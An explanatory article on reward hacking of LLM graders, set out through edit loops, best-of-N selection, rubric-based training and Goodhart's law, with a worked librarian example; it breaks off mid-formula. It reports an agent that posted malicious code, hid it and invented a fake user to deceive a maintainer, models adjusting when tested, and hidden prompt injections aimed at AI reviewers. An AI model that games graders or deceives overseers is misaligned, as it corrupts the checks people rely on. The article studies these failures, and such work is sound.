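# Reward hacking of language-model graders through repeated editing: the case for and against grading as an optimisation target

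## How a language model's grade becomes a target

People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to grade essays, research papers, computer code and the answers of other models. The model returns a score or a verdict, usually with comments. A model in this role is an *LLM grader*; researchers also call it a judge, an evaluator or an AI reviewer. Its grades become targets when people act on them, as when an author rewrites the passage that scored badly, a company keeps the draft that scored best, or a laboratory trains its next model to score higher.

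Critics argue that optimising for a language model's grade ends up exploiting the grader, raising the grade without improving the work. Defenders argue that the grades reflect quality well enough to be worth optimising within limits. The two sides disagree about whether human readers prefer the edited text, whether presentation alone can raise a grade, why repeated editing sometimes leaves the grade unchanged, what happens when the grade is used to train a model, and whether anyone can build a grader or optimisation loop that is hard to exploit.

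### What a grader takes in and gives back

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the grader as a function. It takes the item under review, the criteria, a mode of evaluation and, optionally, a reference such as a model answer. It returns a result, an explanation of it, and suggestions for improvement.

In pointwise mode, the grader scores one item alone, for example 7 out of 10. In pairwise mode it picks the better of two items, and in listwise mode it ranks a whole set. The modes can disagree. Li and colleagues note that a grader can give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to pick A when the two appear side by side. It can also place A above B and B above C without placing A above C. So editing a text to raise its score may produce a different result from editing it to win pairwise comparisons.

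The criteria usually come as a *rubric*, the written list of things that the grader should look for. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a guide for software developers from the company that makes Claude, recommends items that anyone could check (a data file has a price column with numbers in it) over items such as "the data looks good", because vague criteria produce noisy grades. With several items, something has to combine them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the total as a weighted sum:

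r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here x is the task, y the response, cₖ the k-th criterion, s the score on that criterion and wₖ its weight. Whoever sets the weights decides how much an improvement on each criterion raises the grade.

Much of this grading is *reference-free*, meaning the grader has no correct answer to compare with. An essay has no answer key, so the grade depends on the text and on what the model knows about the subject. The grader's reply can still be detailed. For example, OpenAI's format for one type of grader contains a number and a list of reasoning steps, each with a description and a conclusion. When the grade is used to train a model, the number is the reward.

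### An edit loop in two rounds

An *edit loop* is a cycle of grading a piece of work, revising it in response to the grade or comments, and grading it again. A person may do the revising, but in much of the research a language model both grades and revises. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, built a simple edit loop for college application essays. One instance of a model, the judge, scored the current essay and wrote feedback on it. A second instance, the author, rewrote the essay using that feedback, and the judge graded the new version. They ran five rounds, and with the weaker of their two models, the judge's scores diverged from those of human readers.

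An invented case shows what can go on inside such a loop. A librarian drafts a paragraph for a report to the town council:

> The library stayed open until nine on weekdays this spring. Visits went up a lot. This shows that longer hours bring in new readers.

The rubric has three items, each worth up to 5 points: evidence (claims rest on specific facts), reasoning (the conclusion follows from the evidence) and style (the writing is clear and professional). The grader returns 2 for evidence, 2 for reasoning and 3 for style, with comments that "a lot" gives no figure and that nothing in the paragraph shows that the visitors are new.

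For the first round the librarian goes to the records. The door counter shows 4,900 visits, against 4,100 the spring before. The register shows 212 new library cards, against 205. The old conclusion was probably wrong, and the paragraph changes:

The library stayed open until nine on weekdays this spring. Visits rose from 4,100 last spring to 4,900, but new library cards rose only from 205 to 212, so most of the extra visits probably came from existing members.

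The scores go to 4, 4 and 3. The new comments ask for a more thorough analysis and a more professional tone. The librarian has no more facts to add, and writes:

Attendance records show that visits rose from 4,100 last spring to 4,900 after the library extended its weekday hours to nine. New library cards barely rose (212 against 205), which suggests that existing members account for most of the increase.

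| Version | Evidence | Reasoning | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| After round one | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| After round two | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The first revision gave the council real figures and removed a mistaken claim. The second made the paragraph longer without adding any facts. It described the same subtraction as "rigorous" and called for further research without committing anyone to do it. The total rose by 4 points in one round and 3 in the other, so nobody could tell from the totals which gain reflected a real improvement.

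In the first round, the new figures raised the evidence score because they were specific. The grader had no access to the door counter, so invented figures would have raised it just as much. When the grader requests a number, a librarian can check the log, but a language model revising the paragraph alone often has no log to check.

### Revising, choosing, training

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process searches for work that scores higher. One can measure it by counting edits, candidates or training steps, and the process need not come near the best possible score. The pressure affects the work by three routes, which have different lasting effects.

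Developers can now buy a product that takes the librarian's route of revising one text. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a feature in which developers write a rubric, an AI agent does the work, a separate grader reports what falls short, and the agent tries again. The loop runs for three rounds by default and twenty at most. The grader works in its own context window (the text that a model has in front of it), so the agent's reasoning cannot sway it. Anthropic's *Outcomes* explains that the feature is needed because agents are good at producing things that look done, such as a tidy research brief in which a quotation no longer matches its source. Anthropic reports gains in task success of up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, but does not say how it measured success, which matters a good deal if it used a similar grader.

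Scientific authors also revise their papers in response to AI comments. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, says that a Google tool commented on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, before the submission deadline of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Among authors who answered a survey and had experimental results, 31% reported that the comments had prompted them to run new experiments, a substantive change. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, announced the same tool for a sister conference in September 2026. It limited each paper to one run, so authors could revise in response to the comments but could not run the tool again on the revision. By contrast, a free web service, *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, invites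 authors to submit, edit and resubmit.

A loop like this changes the text but not the model that revises it. Nothing carries over to the next document unless someone has worked out what the grader rewards. A human author can do that, and an agent with stored notes might too. Anthropic's announcement also describes a process that reviews an agent's past sessions and saves patterns for later ones.

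In *best-of-N selection*, a model produces N candidates, the grader scores each without commenting, and the highest score wins. Many systems use a looser form with a pass mark. Spiral, a writing tool that Anthropic presents as a customer, scores each draft against a rubric of house principles and the user's own voice, and returns only the drafts that pass. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a pipeline in which the model writes candidate solutions, filters them by its own verification, and passes the remaining ones as guidance to an agent that writes formal proofs. A strict proof checker then makes the final decision, which is not possible for an essay. Selection leaves the model unchanged, and the result doesn't show how many candidates were tried, since a reader given the best of 100 drafts sees only one. The more candidates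 there are, the more likely it is that one has a quirk the grader overrates.

Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains the procedure to developers as one of gradual changes: the system samples many answers and reinforces the best. It needs some spread in the grades, because a model that always gets the minimum or the maximum gives the procedure nothing to work with. In the notation of Shan and Shao, training typically looks for the model π that maximises

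E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average grade. The second penalises the trained model for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. KL measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. A smaller β gives the grade more influence.

Research on this approach has grown quickly. Of the nineteen methods that Shan and Shao tabulate for training on rubrics or similar criteria, fifteen date from 2026. But according to OpenAI's *Graders*, the company is phasing out the graders it offered to outside developers, along with the fine-tuning service they were part of.

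Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the habits it learns from a grader persist in later answers that no grader scores, even after the grader is deleted. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), for example, reports overlong replies and needless reaffirmations from training against a small LLM judge.

### Proxy, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure directly. The grade is a proxy for the quality of the work, and it can be a fair one. The free reviewing service mentioned above built a version that scores research papers from 1 to 10, and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between its score and a human reviewer's, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between two human reviewers is 0.41. But these figures are for papers as submitted, and don't show how well the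 scores would agree after authors had revised their papers to raise the service's score.

*Reward hacking* is a rise in the proxy score while the wanted quality stays flat or falls. It doesn't have to be intentional. The librarian was only following the comments, but the second round still counts as reward hacking if careful readers find the last version no better than the one before. Showing this requires a *held-out check*, a measure of quality that never guided the editing, such as fresh human readers, a different grader or an answer key.

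Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let J₁ be the value of a way of behaving according to the proxy, and J₂ its value according to the true goal. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, a move from π to π′ raises the grade but lowers the quality. A grader is hackable if such a move exists anywhere among all possible essays, so a hackable grader may still show no reward hacking over three rounds of editing on one of them. The formal definition also requires an actual loss, so a grade that rises while quality stays the same does not meet it. Pan and colleagues use a broader criterion, counting any significant divergence between the grader's scores and human scores. This includes essays that improved, but by less than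 the grade indicates. Such cases are better called inflation, and they weaken the case for optimising against grades much less than actual losses in quality do.

The general claim behind these worries is *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his original remark that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory that made many tiny shoes because its managers were judged by the number of shoes produced.

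*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the collapse, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In an edit loop, the weak form wastes rounds, while the strong form makes the draft worse, so the draft from round two can be better than the one from round ten.

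### Chance and tampering

Some rises in a grade don't come from exploiting the grader. A grader may give the same page a 7 and then an 8. A *repeat-grading baseline*, a set of repeated grades for unchanged work, shows how much the grade varies, and a rise after editing means little unless it exceeds that variation.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can make chance look like progress. Suppose ten drafts are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The top draft will then score about 1.5 points above the average by luck. Grading it again would reveal this, because its expected score on a second grading is just the average. If the grader instead overrates long sentences, the top draft will score high every time, and only a held-out check will reveal the error.

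Pass-or-fail graders are vulnerable to repeated attempts because they accept some wrong or poor work. The share they accept is their *false-positive rate*. If that rate is 5% and the grader's errors are independent, a process that submits twenty wrong answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

Hiding instructions to the grader is different from editing a text to score better. An author can plant text in a paper, invisible to human readers, that tells any language model to write a favourable review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids this as prompt injection, and the conference may reject all of an author's submissions for one instance, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. Skalse and colleagues discuss a similar distinction between reward tampering, which corrupts the process that produces the reward, and reward gaming, which earns an undeserved reward without touching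 that process. They find the distinction somewhat imprecise in theory, but for graders it is usually clear enough. A planted instruction replaces the rubric, whereas the librarian's last version earned its 14 points under the rubric as written, and the council could see every word of it.

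## The case against: why a score used as a target is expected to be exploited

The case against optimising for a grade has four premises.

1. The grade differs from quality somewhere, so that some piece of work outscores a better one.
2. A search for higher scores can reach such work.
3. The search gains more from the grader's errors than from real improvement.
4. Nothing in the loop corrects this.

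If all four conditions hold, the grade will keep rising after quality has stopped improving. It is close to a theorem that the grade differs from quality somewhere. Whether a search can reach the grader's errors, and whether anything corrects them, depends on the loop. The hardest condition to settle is whether exploiting errors raises the grade more than improving the work does. There are theorems about this, but each assumes something about how the grader errs, and only measurement can show whether real graders fit the assumption.

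### A grade that never misleads has to rank everything correctly

Skalse and colleagues not only defined hackable proxies but also proved that unhackable ones are rare. Across all possible policies (ways of behaving), including those that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in exactly the same order as the true goal. The only exception is the trivial case in which the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same value. The same result holds among policies that are already close to the best.

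Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room fully or not at all, this proxy is safe, because a higher score means at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for the loss of the kitchen. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that counts rooms equally is also hackable when their values differ enough. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen (worth 3). A rubric that gives equal points to criteria of unequal importance has the same weakness.

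The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy for attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0, though its work is worth twice as much as the first robot's. Language models write by sampling, so the result for policies that involve chance is the relevant one when a grade is used to train a model. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, at least one imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable. This covers choosing from a fixed set of drafts, but it gives no reason to think that a particular grader is such a proxy.

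For LLM graders one hardly needs the theorem, since a grader whose pairwise verdicts contradict each other can't match any consistent ranking by quality.

The theorem leaves open whether a search will ever find the bad move. In the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts excellent work that scores badly, which a search for high scores would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict for this reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from a looser idea, in which a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test, under which such a proxy is hackable if optimising it fully leaves the true reward lower than at the start.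 A grade could overstate every improvement and still not be hackable by this test. Most people who revise an essay against a grader would probably accept that standard.

### Four ways for grade and quality to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure covered by the law, and each has a counterpart in grading.

- *Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. If a grade is quality plus random error, the top essay in a class of thirty probably has both high quality and a lucky error. It is a good essay, but not as good as its mark. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no inexact measure can avoid this.
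- *Extremal* Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the work into a range where the old relationship fails. Among essays of 300 to 1,000 words, the longer ones may well be more thorough, and a grader that rewards length will be roughly right. An edit loop that stretches an essay to 6,000 words has left that range.
- *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Authors who have read widely tend to cite widely. Adding forty references to a finished paper may raise its grade, but the author has still not read them.
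- *Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Suppose a journal screens submissions with an LLM grader. A paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, writes fifty versions of a weak paper, runs the same grader on them and submits the top scorer. The journal's cut-off now helps to select the paper mill's work.

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional kind as the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy a grade is can discount it accordingly. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because the grade may appear to track quality until the search has gone too far.

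Ordinary regressional error makes a grade too high without making the work worse. To argue that optimising for the grade makes the work worse, critics need one of the other kinds of error, or errors with an unusual distribution.

### How far a search gets

Researchers usually measure distance from the starting model by KL. For best-of-N selection there is an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use:

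KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The best of 100 drafts is about 3.6 units (nats) from an ordinary draft, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Each further unit takes nearly three times as many drafts, so selection stays fairly close to what the model would ordinarily write. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards higher scores, can move it further because each step starts where the last one ended. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, this distance (KL) grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. An edit loop also starts each round from the previous round's text, but three rounds may not move the text far.

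Some grading errors are real but practically out of reach. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for errors in a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number and that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. They ran an automated attack that altered a short text piece by piece to raise its score. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, against 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary outputs, but the chat model would almost never have produced it. A model that wrote this text 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the original, further than the best of 60,000 drafts, and its average score would rise by only a few hundredths of a point. Kwa and colleagues didn't search every possible text, so worse errors may exist. Still, a list of inputs that fool a grader is weak evidence about what an edit loop will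 produce, unless someone also shows that the loop reaches them.

### The best of 100 drafts

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, and a grader gives each one a score of Q + E, where Q is the draft's quality and E is the grader's error. Q and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score averages 1.414 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55. To find how much of this is quality, one can use a formula that Gao and colleagues prove for normal errors. With both means at zero, it is

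E[Q | score = s] = s · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the top score is quality, about 1.77.

The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, but the chosen draft is still much better than an average one. A perfect grader would have chosen a draft with a quality of 2.51, so selecting with a grader whose scores are half noise still achieved 71% of the available improvement. Searching more drafts helps further. With 10,000 drafts, the top score averages 5.45 and the quality of that draft averages 2.72. With a much worse grader, whose errors are three times as widely spread as quality, the best of 100 drafts would have a score of 7.93 and a quality of 0.79, which is a small gain but still a gain. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of error, quality would always rise with the score.

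So critics need errors of another kind, which a small change can introduce. Suppose one draft in 100, whatever its quality, contains a phrase that the grader overrates by 10 points. The table gives averages for the winning draft with and without this quirk.

| Drafts | Score, no quirk | Quality, no quirk | Score, with quirk | Quality, with quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.93 | 0.99 |
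| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.89 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 12.13 | 1.06 |

The phrase seldom appears in 10 drafts. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft contains it, and that draft wins even if it is otherwise ordinary. Going from 10 drafts to 100 therefore makes the chosen draft worse, while its score more than doubles. With 1,000 drafts, about ten contain the phrase, so the choice among them again depends partly on merit and quality recovers somewhat.

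### Errors with heavy tails

Quality recovers in that example because the quirk is always worth 10 points. If there were always a rarer phrase worth even more, a longer search would keep finding higher-scoring phrases. Kwa and colleagues study this case, in which the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When two heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an extremely large error on a draft of ordinary quality.

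Kwa and colleagues' theorem on selection assumes that quality and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. If one keeps only the work that scores above some threshold and raises the threshold without limit, the expected quality of that work falls back to the average for unselected work, even though its score keeps rising. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error has light enough tails instead, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a worse outcome than catastrophic Goodhart when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality's, because a higher score then goes with lower quality among the top scores.

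Real graders may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails overall. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, though one test on strings of random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Most LLM graders mark out of 5, 10 or 100, which limits how much they can overrate an essay.

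A cap doesn't make a grade safe, though. Once a search can reliably reach a score of 10, its final draft will be about as good as the average 10-scoring draft it finds. Those drafts may be poor on average if tricks are easier to find than good arguments.

For LLM graders, a more likely source of trouble is error that depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example without heavy tails. In an essay version of their example, a grader scores very good and very bad essays exactly right, but on middling essays it makes errors that average out to zero and spread more widely than quality does. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality, so a check of average bias would find nothing wrong. Yet the very highest scores go mostly to middling essays with a lucky error, because excellent essays never get more than they deserve. If the score threshold is raised far enough, the expected quality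 of the essays that pass it falls back to average.

### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the best-known measurements of the whole pattern. Human judgements cost too much for an experiment of this size, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as the standard of quality. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

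The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, α is roughly the rate of early improvement, and β is roughly how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both α and β take different values in the two formulas, and this β is not the penalty weight that developers set in training. The formulas imply that the gain from best-of-N selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

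Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. The formula therefore predicted results outside the range used to choose it, which is unusual in this literature. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the early shortfall to regressional error and the later decline mostly to extremal error.

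The study's main weakness is that it uses one model's score as its measure of quality. It shows that optimising against a small reward model eventually lowers the score from a bigger one, but no person read the answers to confirm that they had become worse. The models were also small by current standards, and they output numbers without reading a rubric or writing comments.

### What later work confirmed and revised

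Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early rise, in which gains grow with the square root of KL, and add a ceiling. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the designer learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons, of which a share p is relevant to the task at hand. The gain from optimising can't exceed

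σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts because a policy close to the starting model has little room to improve, and a policy that has moved far from it still can't use knowledge that the comparisons never contained. The 100 drafts above fit the first part, which allows a gain of 2.69 at 3.6 nats, while a perfect grader would achieve 2.51. Once KL passes roughly ln(pM), more optimisation brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy.

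Aouad and colleagues tested the role of data, again using a model as the standard of quality. This gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the tests used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and searches over as many as 8,192 answers. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, as the theory predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory implies that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that score by only about 40%.

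The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality shouldn't cause a decline like the one in the 2022 experiments. They infer that error and quality depended on each other in those experiments, so that answers which exploited the proxy also had features that the gold model scored lower. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

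*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies a setup closer to LLM grading as people practise it. Language models judge pairs of short stories, and their written verdicts are used to train a second model to write stories. A larger judge trained on Reddit votes provides the reference for quality. In some runs, the reference rating again rose and then fell. One model trained by a judge that reasons before its verdict reached 803 on the reference judge's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, but had dropped to 501 by the end. Under judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, loosening the limit on how far training could move the story-writing model generally improved the reference rating across the whole range tested, so any peak would lie beyond that range.

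Two of their findings fit poorly with earlier work. Gao and colleagues had found that larger policies did not over-optimise any sooner, but in the new runs with reasoning judges, the largest writer peaked first, at around step 130, followed by a mid-sized one at around step 320 and the two smallest near the end. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that was more accurate on ordinary stories was worse for training. Accuracy on normal work may therefore be a poor guide to how well a grader resists exploitation when used as a target.

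The high ratings also need some caution, because the reference judge saw only two stories at a time. In one group it rated well, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Someone reading a single story might not mind, but an editor reading many of them would.

### Whether anything corrects the error

The fourth premise is true by design in a fully automatic loop, because nothing outside the grader checks the result. It is false if a competent person reads each version and can reject it. Most of the theory concerns measures between these extremes.

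One common safeguard is the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. The model ended up closer to its starting point, but its gold score was no higher for a given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

With heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty can fail altogether. Suppose the grader overrates a certain kind of answer by 1,000 points, and the starting model writes such an answer once in 10,000 tries. If training raises the rate to once in 100, the average score goes up by almost 10. The KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.04 nats, less than a fifth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence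 shrinks towards zero. They don't claim that training will necessarily find such a solution.

New human judgements help more. Gao and colleagues use their formula to calculate the effect of splitting a training run into k stages and retraining the reward model on new comparisons at each stage. The final gold score would rise by β · d · ln k, which offsets the decline caused by extremal error but does not change the regressional shortfall. This calculation is based on the fitted curve and assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

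### Who makes the argument now

Critics differ in how much they claim. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", though they grant that developers had usually avoided the problem so far. They recommend either limiting how hard a system optimises the reward, or using the reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before release. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think the harmful form of Goodhart's law may apply to essentially any algorithm whose use changes a complex environment. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns only that best-of-N selection may become riskier as N grows if the reward model is flawed.

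The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes a definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people who want to stop them can't.

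Field paraphrases an argument attributed to Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the lectures. They argue that developers reward models for high scores rather than teaching them to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton himself said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

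Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. It then hid what it had done and invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. The example shows how far an agent may go to meet an objective. It is weaker evidence about grading essays, because the agent was deceiving a person and wasn't trying to raise a grader's score for a piece of writing.

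The warning applies to grading mainly through the adversarial variant. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. Models of random error don't cover this, because they assume a search finds the grader's mistakes by chance, whereas a capable AI system could work out where the mistakes are and aim for them. Gao and colleagues thought their curves might not hold in that case, and that their own models were too weak to test it.

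Even so, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, according to the summary of a long interview that Patel (2026) gives in *Paul Christiano*. He is doubtful about what comes after, and gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### What the universal claim still needs

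The claim that any score will be exploited goes further than these results. It is false early in optimisation even in the critics' best-known experiment, where the gold score improved before it declined, and defenders build their case on that early improvement. Critics have to claim instead that exploitation comes eventually, so it matters how much optimisation it takes.

Critics would first need to show, using a held-out check, that quality fell or stopped improving. Inflated grades aren't enough, because the 100 drafts produce a gap of 1.77 points while the work improves. The most useful test would compare two sets of essays with the same high grade, one from an edit loop and one that nobody had optimised. If careful readers consistently preferred the unoptimised set, the loop would be finding the grader's errors faster than improvements.

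The evidence also has to come from graders and searches that people use. Most of the mathematics and many of the measurements concern reward models with unbounded numerical scores. An author who revises three times against a rubric marked out of 15 is in a different position from a laboratory that trains a model for thousands of steps. If quality began to fall only after 10,000 drafts, that author would not be affected.

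Critics need to say in advance how much optimisation they expect a grader to withstand. If the grade barely moves over ten rounds, or quality rises with it, they can always reply that a longer search would have found the flaw. The theorem on hackability makes that reply hard to refute, but it also means that no finite experiment could count against their claim. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing a formula at 1,000 samples and testing it at 60,000. Nobody has published a comparable forecast for an LLM grader in an edit loop, with people judging the result.

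## The case for: why people optimise against LLM grades

Defenders of optimising against LLM grades argue that a moderate amount of optimisation improves the work, and that people can stop before it does harm. They can hold this view while accepting that graders have exploitable errors and that every theorem in the critics' case is correct. They also argue that without the grades, most of this work would get feedback from a hurried person or no feedback at all.

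### Why a grade can help

Essays, research plans and replies to worried patients have no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) make this point in *TASTE* about AI safety research, which often involves forecasting risks from AI systems that don't exist yet. Somebody has to judge such work, and experts are slow and expensive.

Judging work can also be easier than producing it. A reader can notice that a conclusion contradicts the data without being able to design the study. A rubric makes judging easier still, because an expert can decide in advance what a good answer must contain. Once a cardiologist has written down that it must say when to call an ambulance, the grader only has to check for that advice, which takes little knowledge of cardiology.

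Comments give an author information as well as pressure to raise the grade. In the librarian's first round, a comment about a missing figure led to the discovery of a mistaken claim. An author can also ignore a bad comment, which a training procedure that receives only a number cannot do. Experiments on revision with and without feedback address whether comments achieve more than asking a model to revise again.

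Finally, defenders argue that optimising against a grade correlated with quality should improve quality for a while. Gao and colleagues saw this early in their curves, and the best of 100 drafts showed it too. Defenders propose stopping while quality is still improving, but they need either a held-out check or a mathematical guarantee to know when to stop.

### From AI feedback to rubric rewards

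*Constitutional AI* (2022) made training on AI judgements well known. In it, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful content with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative question, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model to give the rewritten answers directly.

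In the second stage, the retrained model wrote two answers to each question, and a language model used a principle to pick the better one. The developers trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's scores from the reward model. Human labels still guided the training for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers tested the finished models by talking to them, and preferred those trained on AI judgements to those trained on human labels for harm. But Bai and colleagues found that too much training made the models give harsh replies and use stock phrases of reassurance.

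The AI judge in that procedure answers one broad question about a pair of texts. Rubric rewards break the question into specific criteria. Suppose developers are training a model on medical questions, including one from someone who gets chest pain when climbing stairs. A doctor writes three criteria: the answer says when to call an ambulance (5 points), it recommends seeing a doctor soon even if the pain passes (3), and it avoids jargon (2). The model writes four answers. The grader checks each one against each criterion, and the totals are 10, 7, 5 and 2.

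In a common version of the method, the training procedure then subtracts the group's average, here 6, from each grade, which leaves +4, +1, −1 and −4. It makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest changes for the best and worst, and repeats this for thousands of questions. Subtracting the average also cancels out any generosity that the grader shows equally to every answer, so the damage comes from errors that favour some answers over others.

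In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models on medical and scientific questions using criteria written for each question. Rubrics are attractive partly because developers can repair them. If a model starts to mention ambulances in answers about mild rashes, they can find the criterion responsible and rewrite it. The cause is much harder to find from a single score out of 10.

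### What a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* contains a formal version of the claim that optimising a correlated grade can be safe. Its main theorem gives a lower limit on the gain in quality:

ΔQ/σ_Q ≥ (1/r) · [ΔG/σ_G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

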